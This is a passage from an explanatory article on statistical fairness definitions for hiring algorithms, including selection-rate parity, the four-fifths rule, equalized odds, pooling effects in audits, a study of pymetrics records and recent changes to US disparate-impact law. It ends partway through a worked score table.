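# Statistical definitions of algorithmic fairness and how lay people understand them

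## Selections, errors and three meanings of an equal chance

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether decisions that computers make, or help people make, treat different groups fairly. Employers use algorithms to screen CVs, lenders use them to predict who will repay, and some courts use them to predict whether a person under arrest will commit a crime or miss a hearing if released before trial. In each case, an institution chooses among people using predictions, some of which turn out to be wrong. Much of the field consists of statistical definitions of fairness, which compare how often the algorithm selects people in each group and how often it is wrong about them.

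Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, report more than fifty definitions of algorithmic fairness, many of them incompatible with one another, and regard the choice among them as a value judgement that depends on the setting. The European Union's AI Act gives limited help with that choice. As Barr, Erdelyi and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Review of Fairness and a Practical Guide*, the Act defines neither bias nor fairness, although it requires the makers of high-risk systems, including hiring tools, to document how well a system performs for the particular groups it is meant for. It does not specify which measure of performance should be equal across groups.

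In *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan reduce the dozens of fairness criteria to essentially three. Each requires a different quantity to be the same for every group. These are close to three things a person might mean by saying that everyone should have an equal chance.

### What a selection algorithm does

A selection algorithm takes what an institution knows about a person and returns a yes or a no. It usually works in two steps. First, a statistical model fitted to past cases turns the person's details into a score, such as the estimated probability that a borrower will repay. The institution then says yes to everyone above a chosen threshold, or to the highest scorers until it has no room left.

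*Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (Kaya and Bogers, 2025) describes a system of this kind at Jobindex, which runs Denmark's largest job portal. The model scores how well a CV matches a job posting. Recruiters receive a list of the highest scorers from a database of more than 160,000 CVs and decide whom to contact. Selection here means a place on the recruiter's list, not a job offer. Real decisions also have more than two options. A judge can set bail or order supervision, and a loan officer can change the terms. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) observes that fairness research often reduces such decisions to releasing or detaining a defendant, or granting or denying a loan.

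Audits mostly concern protected groups, meaning people who share a characteristic, such as race, sex, religion or disability, that discrimination law covers because it has been used to justify treating people unfairly. An audit may also need to examine combinations of these characteristics, because a tool can appear to treat men and women equally, and Black and white applicants equally, while disadvantaging Black women. New York City's *Bias Audit* rule for automated hiring tools, in force since 2023, requires separate figures for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for the two combined.

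*Classification* explains that a model can still infer a protected characteristic after it is deleted from the data, because many other details are weakly correlated with it. A visit to one website may be only slightly more common among women than men, but a whole browsing history can identify a person's sex quite accurately. Auditors therefore look at what the algorithm does to each group.

### Four counts

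Take a job with many applicants. Each applicant is either qualified or not, and the tool either selects or rejects them, so that everyone falls into one of four counts:

- selected and qualified, a true positive;
- selected but unqualified, a false positive;
- rejected though qualified, a false negative;
- rejected and unqualified, a true negative.

Statisticians call the grid of these four counts a confusion matrix. An auditor fills in one grid for each group and compares them.

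A "positive" decision can be good or bad for the person it affects. In hiring, it is the decision the applicant hopes for, and a false negative is a qualified applicant who is rejected. In research on pretrial detention, the positive decision is usually detention. Mitchell and colleagues, for example, code both rearrest and detention as 1, so a false positive is someone who is detained but would not have been rearrested. In the hiring example below, a positive is always a selection.

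Calculating the counts also requires knowing who is qualified. In practice, auditors and developers rely on an outcome label, a recorded fact such as "repaid the loan" that they treat as the truth. These records are incomplete, because a bank never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. They can also be skewed. As Mitchell and colleagues note, immigrant communities have historically done more of their borrowing informally, so a credit file that counts only bank loans understates how reliably their members repay. To set these problems aside, in the example a perfect independent test is given to all applicants, including the rejected ones, so any remaining dispute over the tools is about fairness and not about the data.

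### The rates

Every rate below is a conditional probability. Y = 1 means "qualified", Y = 0 means "unqualified", D = 1 means "selected", and G is the applicant's group. P(event | condition) is the share of people meeting the condition for whom the event is true.

- The base rate, P(Y = 1 | G), is the share of a group that is qualified. It describes the applicants, and no choice of tool alters it.
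- The selection rate, P(D = 1 | G), is the share of a group that the tool selects.
- The true positive rate, P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G), is the share of a group's qualified members whom the tool selects. The rest of them make up the false negative rate.
- The false positive rate, P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G), is the share of a group's unqualified members whom the tool selects.
- The share of the selected who are qualified, P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G), also goes by the names positive predictive value and precision.

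The true positive rate and the share of the selected who are qualified are easy to confuse because both count the people who are qualified and selected. The true positive rate divides that count by the number of qualified people, to show how often they are selected, while the other measure divides it by the number of people selected. Suppose a group has 60 qualified members and a tool selects 48 of them along with 8 unqualified members. The true positive rate is 48 out of 60, or 80%, and the share of the selected who are qualified is 48 out of 56, or about 86%.

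Unlike the other measures of a tool, the selection rate can be calculated without knowing who is qualified. In the worked example in the New York City rule, a tool that screens CVs selects 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%). The auditor can calculate both rates without knowing whether any of the people selected could do the job.

### Three tools and two groups

Groups A and B each have 100 applicants. Sixty applicants in group A are qualified, compared with 30 in group B. An employer is considering three screening tools, each of which selects a somewhat different set of applicants.

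| | Tool 1, group A | Tool 1, group B | Tool 2, group A | Tool 2, group B | Tool 3, group A | Tool 3, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected and qualified | 48 | 24 | 48 | 24 | 42 | 27 |
| Selected but unqualified | 8 | 14 | 12 | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| Rejected though qualified | 12 | 6 | 12 | 6 | 18 | 3 |
| Rejected and unqualified | 32 | 56 | 28 | 64 | 37 | 52 |
| Base rate | 60% | 30% | 60% | 30% | 60% | 30% |
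| Selection rate | 56% | 38% | 60% | 30% | 45% | 45% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 30% | 8.6% | 7.5% | 25.7% |
| Share of the selected who are qualified | 85.7% | 63.2% | 80% | 80% | 93.3% | 60% |

Tool 1 has the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate in both groups. Tool 2 has the same true positive rate in both groups, and the people it selects are equally likely to be qualified whichever group they come from. Tool 3 selects the same share of each group, but every other rate in the table that depends on the tool differs between the groups.

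Comparing the tools' overall accuracy does not settle the matter. Tool 2 is narrowly the most accurate, sorting 164 of the 200 applicants correctly, against 160 for Tool 1 and 158 for Tool 3, but it sorts 88% of group B correctly and only 76% of group A. Equal accuracy in the two groups, which is one of the definitions in the literature, is not enough either. Tool 3 meets that definition exactly, with 79 correct decisions and 21 errors in each group. In group A, 18 of the 21 errors are qualified people whom it turned away, while in group B, 18 of the 21 are unqualified people whom it let through. Equal accuracy counts both kinds of error the same, so it does not reflect this difference, which would matter to a rejected applicant in group A.

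### What "an equal chance" leaves open

Kaya and Bogers interviewed 40 people with a stake in the Danish system: recruiters, other agency staff, job seekers and client companies. They asked each person what fairness in hiring meant before offering any definition. Several answered in terms of chances. An HR partner at a gas company said that "everybody has an equal chance to get to an interview" or, in the end, the job. An employer branding consultant at the agency gave much the same answer but could not say what it would mean in practice. That is not surprising, because "an equal chance" does not specify which outcome the chance refers to or among whom it should be equal.

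An equal chance can mean that each group has the same chance of selection, so an applicant picked at random from group A is as likely to be selected as one picked at random from group B. Tool 3 meets this condition, selecting 45% of each group. Tool 1 selects 56% of group A and 38% of group B, and Tool 2 selects applicants from group A at twice the rate of those from group B. This condition is usually called equal selection rates, demographic parity or statistical parity.

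An equal chance can also mean that qualified people have the same chance in each group. Most of the people Kaya and Bogers interviewed leaned towards this meaning. One recruiter, a team leader, said that whatever your origin, age or gender, "you can be contacted with a job, if you have the qualifications". Kaya and Bogers used such answers to write a definition in which all qualified candidates for a job have the same probability of coming to a recruiter's attention, of hearing from one, or of applying, regardless of their sensitive characteristics. They class this as fairness between individuals, but if every qualified person has the same probability of selection, the true positive rates of the groups must also be equal, a condition called equal opportunity. Tools 1 and 2 meet this condition, with a rate of 80% in both groups. Tool 3 does not, since a qualified applicant has a 70% chance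 of selection in group A and a 90% chance in group B.

Tools 1 and 2 differ in how they treat unqualified applicants. Tool 1 selects a fifth of them in each group, so it meets the stricter condition of equalized odds. With Tool 2, an unqualified applicant from group A is three and a half times as likely to be selected as one from group B. Whether that wrongs anyone depends on whether unqualified applicants also have a claim to equal chances, which the phrase "an equal chance for everyone who is qualified" leaves open.

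An equal chance can also mean that selected people are equally likely to be qualified whichever group they come from, which is called predictive parity. This would be odd for an applicant to ask for, but natural for a manager who wants to trust the shortlist equally for both groups. Tool 2 achieves it, since 80% of the people it selects from each group are qualified. With Tool 3, 3 of the 45 people selected from group A cannot do the job, compared with 18 of the 45 from group B.

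Mitchell and colleagues connect these conditions with different points of view. Conditions that group people by their actual outcome, such as equal true positive rates, fit the perspective of the people being evaluated. Conditions that group people by the decision fit the perspective of the decision-maker, who knows the prediction but not the outcome when deciding. Equal selection rates make sense where everyone wants the same decision regardless of their outcome, or where nobody can measure the outcome well.

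The conditions also have a common form. In *Fair equality of chances*, Loi, Herlitz and Heidari state a principle that people who are equal in whatever justifies unequal results should have the same expected benefit, whatever their group. If qualification is the justification and selection is the benefit, the principle yields equalized odds. If the decision is put in place of the justification and the true outcome in place of the benefit, it yields equal predictive values for both the selected and the rejected. Equal selection rates also fit if we assume that nothing about the applicants justifies a difference. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML* (2018) likewise treats statistical parity as a special case of equality of opportunity, along with equal odds and equal predictive values. So people who disagree about the three tools may all sincerely be asking for equal chances.

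Everyday tests of fairness can hide the ambiguity. Several participants in Kaya and Bogers's study proposed checking a shortlist against the pool it came from. One recruiter thought there would be a problem if the pool were half women and a list of 20 had 18 women on it. Another interviewee thought that if five of the 25 qualified people in a database were women, it would be normal for one in five of those contacted to be a woman. The first test uses the whole pool and the second only its qualified members, so they can give different results. In the example, group B makes up half of the 200 applicants but only a third of the 90 qualified ones. Tool 3's list is half group B, so it passes the first test and fails the second. Tool 2's list is one third group B, so it fails the first and passes the second. Tool 1's list is about 40% group B and fails both, even though the tool gives qualified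 people the same chance in each group. The list is out of proportion because it includes 14 unqualified people from group B and 8 from group A. A head count of the shortlist therefore cannot establish whether qualified people had equal chances, unless one also knows how many of those on it are qualified.

With base rates of 60% and 30%, no useful tool can equalize all these chances at once, so the employer has to choose which to equalize. That choice raises a moral question about which of these equalities fairness requires and an empirical question about which of them people mean when they say that everyone should have an equal chance, and the two questions may have different answers.

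## Equal selection rates and the four-fifths rule

Only Tool 3 has equal selection rates, meaning that P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B), so knowing an applicant's group doesn't help predict whether the tool selected them. Few tools meet this condition exactly, so auditors measure how far a tool departs from it. They can subtract one group's selection rate from the other's, but in hiring they more often calculate an impact ratio by dividing a group's selection rate by the highest group's rate.

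Tool 1 selects 56% of group A and 38% of group B, a difference of 18 percentage points and an impact ratio of 0.68. Tool 2 selects 60% of group A and 30% of group B, a difference of 30 points and a ratio of 0.50. Tool 3 selects 45% of each group, a difference of 0 and a ratio of 1.

The difference and the ratio can give different impressions of the same selection rates. A tool that selects 90% of one group and 72% of another has the same 18-point difference as Tool 1, but its ratio is 0.80. When places are scarce, the difference will look small. If an employer takes 5% of the men who apply and 2% of the women, the rates are only three points apart, but a man is two and a half times as likely to be selected as a woman. The ratio also has a weakness, because it depends on whether one counts selections or rejections. The same employer rejects 95% of the men and 98% of the women, and those rates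 are almost equal. Hiring audits count selections because applicants want to be selected.

### Equal numbers and conditional parity

Equal selection rates produce equal numbers of selected people only when the groups are the same size, as they are in the running example. If group A had 200 applicants and group B had 100, taking 45 people from each would select 22.5% of group A and 45% of group B. Selecting equal numbers can make sense for other purposes, such as balancing a committee, but it makes a person's chances depend on how many others from the same group applied.

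Another variant, conditional parity, requires equal selection rates only among people who are alike in some legitimate respect. Suppose a warehouse job requires a forklift licence, held by 80 of 100 applicants in one group and 40 of 100 in another. The employer selects half the licence holders in each group and nobody else, so the overall selection rates are 40% and 20%, an impact ratio of 0.50. Among licence holders the ratio is 1, and few people would blame the employer for the overall gap.

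The result then depends on which respects are considered legitimate. Almost any gap in selection rates disappears if one compares people who are alike in enough ways, including ways unrelated to the work. If the employer required a university degree for the warehouse job and treated all graduates alike, it would satisfy conditional parity among graduates, and the objection would be to the degree requirement itself. If one instead compares qualified applicants only with each other, and does the same for unqualified applicants, conditional parity is equivalent to equalized odds, which Tool 1 satisfies.

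### A perfect tool fails and a careless one passes

Suppose the employer could give every applicant the perfect test and select exactly those who pass. The employer would make no mistakes, but would select 60% of group A and 30% of group B. The impact ratio would be 0.50, no better than Tool 2's.

The employer would have to make mistakes on purpose to equalize the rates. Selecting 45 people from each group, for example, means rejecting 15 qualified people in group A and accepting 15 unqualified people in group B. Any common rate between 30% and 60% results in 30 errors among the 200 applicants, and any rate outside that range results in more. An impact ratio of 0.8 requires at least 18 errors, which is the number made by selecting all 60 qualified applicants from group A and 48 people from group B, 18 of them unqualified.

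A tool can also pass while serving one group very badly. Suppose the employer tests everyone in group A and picks 40 qualified people, then picks 40 people from group B at random. Both selection rates are 40%, but on average only 12 of the 40 people from group B can do the job. A qualified applicant has a 67% chance of selection in group A and 40% in group B. Most of the recruits from group B would then fail, and the employer's records would make the whole group look unsuited to the work. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues warned in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012) that an employer could do this deliberately, choosing unqualified members of a group to justify discriminating against it later.

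Selecting people at random also passes the test. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) gives an invented example of a bank that preselects mortgage applications from 2,000 younger and 6,000 more experienced workers. With one set of figures, the bank preselects 30% of each age group. It also preselects 30% of those who would repay and 30% of those who would not, so its model is no more useful than a lottery. Selection rates alone would not reveal this, because they don't depend on who would have repaid.

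### When equal rates are a reasonable demand

These objections all depend on knowing who is qualified, and often we don't. Bargh and colleagues say this is why many legal and professional frameworks rely on selection rates, which an auditor can calculate without that knowledge. If the record of who is "qualified" comes from managers who mark one group down, a tool that predicts the record perfectly will repeat their prejudice, and the gap between 60% and 30% may reflect that prejudice more than any difference between the applicants.

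That argument supports equal rates only if the true base rates are close. An unreliable outcome label is a good reason to distrust the measured gap, but it doesn't prove there is no gap. If careful testing showed that 60% of group A and 45% of group B could do the job, the managers' records would be wrong, but equal selection rates would still require rejecting some people who could do the job or selecting some who couldn't.

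Others defend equal rates even where the gap is real, because they consider the gap itself unjust. Suppose fewer people in group B are qualified because the only local college refused to admit them. An employer who selects strictly on qualifications then passes the effects of the college's discrimination on to the job market. Equal selection rates would stop that, but they would harm people who had no part in the discrimination. Tool 3 rejects 18 qualified applicants from group A and accepts 18 people from group B who cannot do the job. How much that matters depends on the job. The case for equal rates is fairly strong for an apprenticeship, where people learn most of what they need after they arrive, but weak for surgeons.

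Bargh and colleagues recommend checking whether base rates differ between groups before relying on equal selection rates. This seems sensible, but it requires knowing the base rates, and the definition was attractive because it could be used without them.

### The four-fifths rule

US employment law can require an employer to justify how it selects people if selection rates differ greatly between groups, but a large gap does not prove that the employer has discriminated.

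The main statute is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans employment discrimination because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court held that the ban covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", a doctrine called disparate impact. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, recounts the case. Duke Power required employees to have a high-school education or pass a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black applicants, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held that good intentions did not excuse the requirements. Treating all high-school graduates alike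 would not have been a defence, because the Court objected to the education requirement itself.

In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and three other federal bodies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the Guidelines, a selection procedure with an adverse impact on a race, sex or ethnic group counts as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it. To validate a procedure, the employer must have evidence that its scores predict job performance, that it samples the work itself, or that it measures a trait important for success in the job. The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb that treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact.

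A ratio below 0.8 does not show why the groups' selection rates differ. When base rates differ, even a perfectly accurate tool can fall below 0.8. A tool can also fall below 0.8 because it measures something irrelevant to the job that one group has more of, as in *Griggs*. The ratio can be the same in both cases, so an investigator has to check whether what the tool measures is relevant to the job.

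A disparate-impact case that reaches trial therefore has three steps:

1. The person complaining must show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact. General figures about the workforce are not enough. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court refused to infer discrimination simply from a high percentage of nonwhite workers in an Alaska company's cannery jobs and a low percentage in its other jobs.
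2. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the person complaining can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

Suppose an applicant from group B challenges Tool 2, whose ratio is 0.50. The employer can reply that 80% of the people the tool selects are qualified, compared with 16% of those it rejects, which is strong evidence that it measures what the job requires. The applicant might then point to Tool 1, which has a higher ratio of 0.68. Both tools select 72 qualified people, but Tool 1 selects 22 unqualified people and Tool 2 selects 18. The case could depend on whether Tool 1 still counts as "equally effective". An employer using Tool 3 would not need to make this defense, because its ratio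 is 1 and the Guidelines do not require an employer to validate a procedure that has no adverse impact, even though this one rejects 30% of the qualified people in group A and only 10% in group B.

### Ratios in small samples

An impact ratio does not reflect how many people applied. If an employer selects six of ten men and four of ten women, the ratio is 0.67, but selecting one more woman and one fewer man would raise it to 1. Auditors therefore often also check whether the gap is larger than chance would readily produce.

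Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, combine the two checks. They find adverse impact only where the ratio is below 0.8 and the following statistic is at least 1.96:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ is the selection rate of the most-selected group, s₂ is the selection rate of the group being compared with it, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in each group, and p is the share selected from the two groups combined. If the tool gave both groups the same chance of selection, the test statistic would still reach 1.96 or more in either direction about 5% of the time.

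For Tool 1, p is 0.47 and z is 2.55, so the tool has an adverse impact by both checks. With half as many applicants, 50 in each group, and the same selection rates, the ratio would still be 0.68, but z would drop to 1.80 and the gap would no longer be statistically significant. In very large samples, even a small gap can be statistically significant. With 10,000 applicants in each group and selection rates of 50% and 48%, z is 2.83, although the ratio is 0.96 and hardly anyone would call the gap serious. Requiring both checks screens out flukes and trivial gaps, but an employer with few applicants can have a severe gap for years without any single audit detecting it.

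### Local Law 144 and the problem of pooling

Under New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 and the bias audit rule that implements it, employers who use automated hiring tools must have an independent auditor calculate impact ratios and publish a summary of the results. The law sets no minimum ratio. In the rule's example of a CV-screening tool, the ratio for women is 0.98.

Bommasani and colleagues cite research showing that the law has had limited effect because employers have discretion over whether their tools fall within its scope. They see a second weakness in how the data can be combined. A company that sells a tool to many employers can give the auditor data from all of them, and the city's example appears to merge the data before calculating any ratios.

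Merging can hide a gap completely. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the same researchers, illustrates this with a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs. Averaged together, the two patterns cancel out. But pooling can hide a gap even when every job disadvantages the same group. Suppose a tool screens 1,000 people from each of groups A and B for two jobs:

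| | Group A: applied | Group A: selected | Group B: applied | Group B: selected | Impact ratio for group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 250 | 200 (80%) | 750 | 450 (60%) | 0.75 |
| Finance job | 750 | 300 (40%) | 250 | 50 (20%) | 0.50 |
| Both jobs together | 1,000 | 500 (50%) | 1,000 | 500 (50%) | 1.00 |

Group B has the lower selection rate in both jobs, and both gaps are far too large to be due to chance. The gaps vanish when the figures for the two jobs are pooled, because most of group B applied for the warehouse job, which has a higher selection rate.

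Pooling can also create a gap where there was none. Suppose the applicants are the same, but the warehouse job's selection rate is 60% for both groups and the finance job's is 20% for both. The pooled selection rates are then 30% for group A and 50% for group B, a ratio of 0.60.

Comparing selection rates separately for each job is a form of conditional parity that conditions on a legitimate factor, the job people applied for. Bommasani and colleagues argue that the federal guidance already requires this. The guidance was written to identify discrimination by a single employer and applies job by job, so they consider pooling all of a vendor's clients at best an incomplete way to apply it.

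### What one vendor's records show

They could test how much this matters because the vendor pymetrics gave them its records from December 2018 to December 2022. The records cover almost 3.4 million applicants, 4.2 million applications and 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Under the agreement, pymetrics could ask them to remove confidential information but could not veto the findings.

Applicants to these employers played 12 or 16 short online games, which pymetrics used to measure traits such as processing speed, planning and willingness to take risks. For each client, it trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model then scored each applicant between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommended those who scored above 0.5. On average, it recommended 58% of applications. The researchers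 treat the rest as rejections, because a position attracted about 2,400 applications on average and managers were unlikely to look at those pymetrics had not recommended.

Pooled across all positions, the results look acceptable. White applicants had the highest selection rate, at 58.3%, and Black applicants the lowest of the four main groups, at 52.5%, for a ratio of 0.90. Earlier research by pymetrics had also found no gap that would prompt scrutiny. The picture changes when the researchers apply both checks to each position that had at least 30 applicants who reported their race:

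| | Asian | Black | Hispanic or Latino | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, all positions pooled | 53.3% | 52.5% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 5.3% | 10.6% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 14.7% | 25.9% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Further recommendations if those positions had matched the most-selected group's rate | 29,320 | 11,513 | 647 | 1,519 |

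About one position in ten had an adverse impact on Black applicants, but these positions received a quarter of all applications from Black people. Grouping the positions by type of occupation was enough to hide most of this adverse impact again. Architecture and engineering was the only type in which a group's combined ratio stayed below 0.8, at 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants.

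Differences between men and women were small, and fewer than 2% of positions had an adverse impact on women. But when the researchers combined sex with race, they found that 44% of applications from Black women went to positions with an adverse impact on Black women.

The share of positions with an adverse impact depends somewhat on whether the tests are corrected for chance. Across hundreds of tests, some gaps will pass the 1.96 mark by luck, so the figures in the table include a correction. Without it, the share would be 17.6% for Black applicants and would rise from 0.8% to 6.1% for Hispanic applicants. The finding for Black applicants is therefore fairly robust, while most of the apparent cases for Hispanic applicants could be chance. The researchers also think they undercounted these positions, because only about 40% of applicants reported their race, which left too few to test in many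 positions.

The researchers had no measure of how good the applicants were or how well the games predict performance. They found the kind of gap that employers would have to explain under the Guidelines, but they can't tell whether the employers had an explanation. They also can't tell whether pymetrics could have built equally useful models with smaller gaps. The games may also differ from other kinds of screening, such as automated CV screening. The result is more worrying because, according to the researchers, pymetrics aims to remove bias from each model before using it, and the games contain no obvious demographic information.

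The records also show that some applicants were rejected for every position they applied to, a harm that no comparison of group rates can detect. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none. If each position had rejected applicants independently at the average rate of 42%, the figure would have been about 3%. The researchers used the actual rejection rate of each position and also found that, whatever the number of applications, more people were rejected every time than independent decisions would produce. This is probably because pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so similar models repeatedly scored the same performance. By contrast, in an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies, rejections coincided about as often as they would if decisions were independent.

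Of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4% (around 20) were turned down for all of them. This is a small group, but total rejection was also more common than chance would predict in the much larger groups who applied to two or three. The researchers then had pymetrics score about 940 applicants with 495 of its models. Each applicant would have received a recommendation from at least 52 models, so nobody was unsuitable for everything. Even so, in simulations of people applying to a realistic range of jobs, it took 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. All of this could happen with an impact ratio of 1 at every position, as long as the people turned down everywhere came equally from every group.

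### Disparate-impact law in late 2026

The federal government no longer wants to enforce disparate-impact liability, the doctrine that gave the four-fifths rule its force. On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to end such liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in Taft's *Executive Order 14281*. The order directs agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, according to the National Association of Realtors, and directs the attorney general to examine whether federal law overrides similar state laws. The EEOC had made hiring technology a priority, but the order makes it difficult for the agency to pursue tools that discriminate unintentionally, according to *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), an annual review by the law firm Seyfarth Shaw.

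On 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel went further and declared the EEOC's approach unconstitutional. It argues mainly that nearly every hiring practice affects some group more than another, and that validating a test under the Guidelines is so burdensome that employers will protect themselves by adjusting their results by race. An employer must document between 19 and 34 "essential" items, depending on the type of validation. The office's main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the city of New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better. The Supreme Court held that this was itself unlawful discrimination, since the city had no strong evidence that it would have been liable for using the results.

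The office would keep disparate impact only as a way of uncovering practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination. Employers would only have to show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and ordinary requirements such as aptitude tests would count as job-related unless someone proved otherwise. If the cost or effectiveness of an alternative were open to reasonable debate, the employer's judgement would prevail. On this reading, the employer using Tool 2 would win easily, because the four extra unqualified recruits under Tool 1 are enough to make its effectiveness as a substitute debatable.

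Former leaders of the agencies concerned dispute the opinion, according to Husch Blackwell. They argue that the Supreme Court has repeatedly treated the bans on intentional discrimination and on disparate impact as compatible, and that the opinion relies on a concurrence in *Ricci* that no other justice joined. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, defends disparate-impact doctrine in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. In her view, the law applies the right test to any screening device, including an automated one: whether it measures what the job requires.

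The disagreement is partly about how employers behave. If employers can afford validation, the four-fifths rule leads them to check whether their tests work, as Burrows hopes. If they can't, they have a reason to aim for equal selection rates regardless of applicants' qualifications, as the Justice Department fears. The pymetrics records give only limited support to the department's claim that almost every practice has a disparate impact. Gaps of some size may be nearly universal, but about nine in ten of the positions tested did not have an adverse impact on Black applicants by the two checks together. However, pymetrics tries to avoid such gaps, and other tests may do worse.

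The EEOC has proposed rescinding the Guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review, and the National Law Review noted that the government's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. There was no sign of that rule by early December. The EEOC says rescission would not affect how other agencies apply the Guidelines. Greene's (2026) *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* reported that the commission also voted 2–1 in July to propose ending the annual reports that larger employers file on the race and sex of their workers. Those reports cover workforces rather than applicants, so they cannot be used to calculate an impact ratio, but without them outsiders would have less reason to ask for one.

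None of these steps repeals the three-step test, which Congress wrote into Title VII in 1991. HR Law Watch (2026) advises employers that they remain liable under Title VII and under state and local laws, even if federal priorities change. Experts interviewed for *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance 'Gray Area'* (Maurer, 2026) also warned employers against abandoning adverse-impact analysis. Selection rates would keep some legal use even under the Justice Department's view, because its Office of Legal Counsel accepts statistics as one piece of evidence of intentional discrimination. The courts may still narrow the doctrine themselves. In October, Law360's *Employment Authority* reported that a disparate-impact case was on its way to the Supreme Court and could affect employment law.

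## Equal opportunity and equalized odds

An employer with a perfect test would fail the four-fifths rule in the running example but satisfy both equal opportunity and equalized odds. Selecting exactly the qualified applicants gives a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 0% in each group, whatever the base rates. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed the two definitions in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* partly because requiring equal selection rates rules out a perfect predictor, which they argued can hardly be discriminatory.

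Equalized odds requires that, once we know whether an applicant is qualified, knowing their group doesn't help predict whether the tool selected them:

P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for both y = 1 and y = 0.

Equalized odds requires equal true positive rates (y = 1) and equal false positive rates (y = 0) across groups. Equal opportunity keeps only the condition for y = 1, which Hardt and colleagues call the "advantaged" outcome, such as repaying a loan. It puts no limit on how a lender treats people who would default. Neither definition requires predictive parity, and when base rates differ between groups, no useful but imperfect tool can satisfy both predictive parity and equalized odds.

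Their other reason is that both definitions make the employer bear more of the loss from its tool's mistakes. Every real tool rejects some qualified people. If an employer knows less about group B, perhaps because it has employed few people from that group, its tool may miss more of the group's qualified applicants, who can do little about it. Both definitions require the employer to give them the same chance as qualified applicants in group A. An employer that does so by accepting more doubtful applicants from group B loses money because of its poor information, and can reduce that loss by collecting better information.

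### Forerunners and a confusion over names

Researchers studying educational and employment tests had arrived at the same definitions about forty years earlier. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, trace equal opportunity to Nancy Cole, who in 1973 defined fairness as equal true positive rates in all groups. In 1976 Petersen and Novick considered equal true positive rates together with equal true negative rates, which is equivalent to equalized odds because the true negative rate is one minus the false positive rate.

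Robert Thorndike's definition, a rival to Cole's, required the ratio of people selected to people qualified to be the same in each group. Tool 2 meets this condition because it selects 60 people from group A, where 60 are qualified, and 30 from group B, where 30 are qualified. However, a fifth of the people it selects are unqualified. Work on such definitions largely stopped after 1976. In 2001, Cole called the results "ultimately disappointing" because nobody had found a generally accepted way to tell whether a test was fair.

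The name "equal opportunity" can be confusing. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, write that Hardt and colleagues use it for equal false positive rates, but the 2016 definition requires equal true positive rates. The mistake is easy to make because a positive in pretrial research is usually a detention, so giving people who would not reoffend the same chance of release in each group means equalizing false positive rates. This is the same idea as in the 2016 definition, applied to a different rate. Equalized odds avoids the confusion because it requires both rates to be equal across groups.

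### How to adjust a finished score

Hardt and colleagues also showed how to make a finished tool meet either definition without retraining it. The method needs only each person's score and group, plus past records of how scores relate to outcomes in each group. Suppose a new tool gives each of the 200 applicants in the running example an accurate score, meaning that 70% of the people who score 70%, for example, are qualified.

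| Score | Group A: applicants | Group A: qualified | Group B: applicants | Group B: qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 30 | 21 | 20 | 14 |
| 50% | 12 | 6 | 20 | 10 |
| 30% | 20 | 6 | 20 | 6 |
| 0% | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 100 | 30 |

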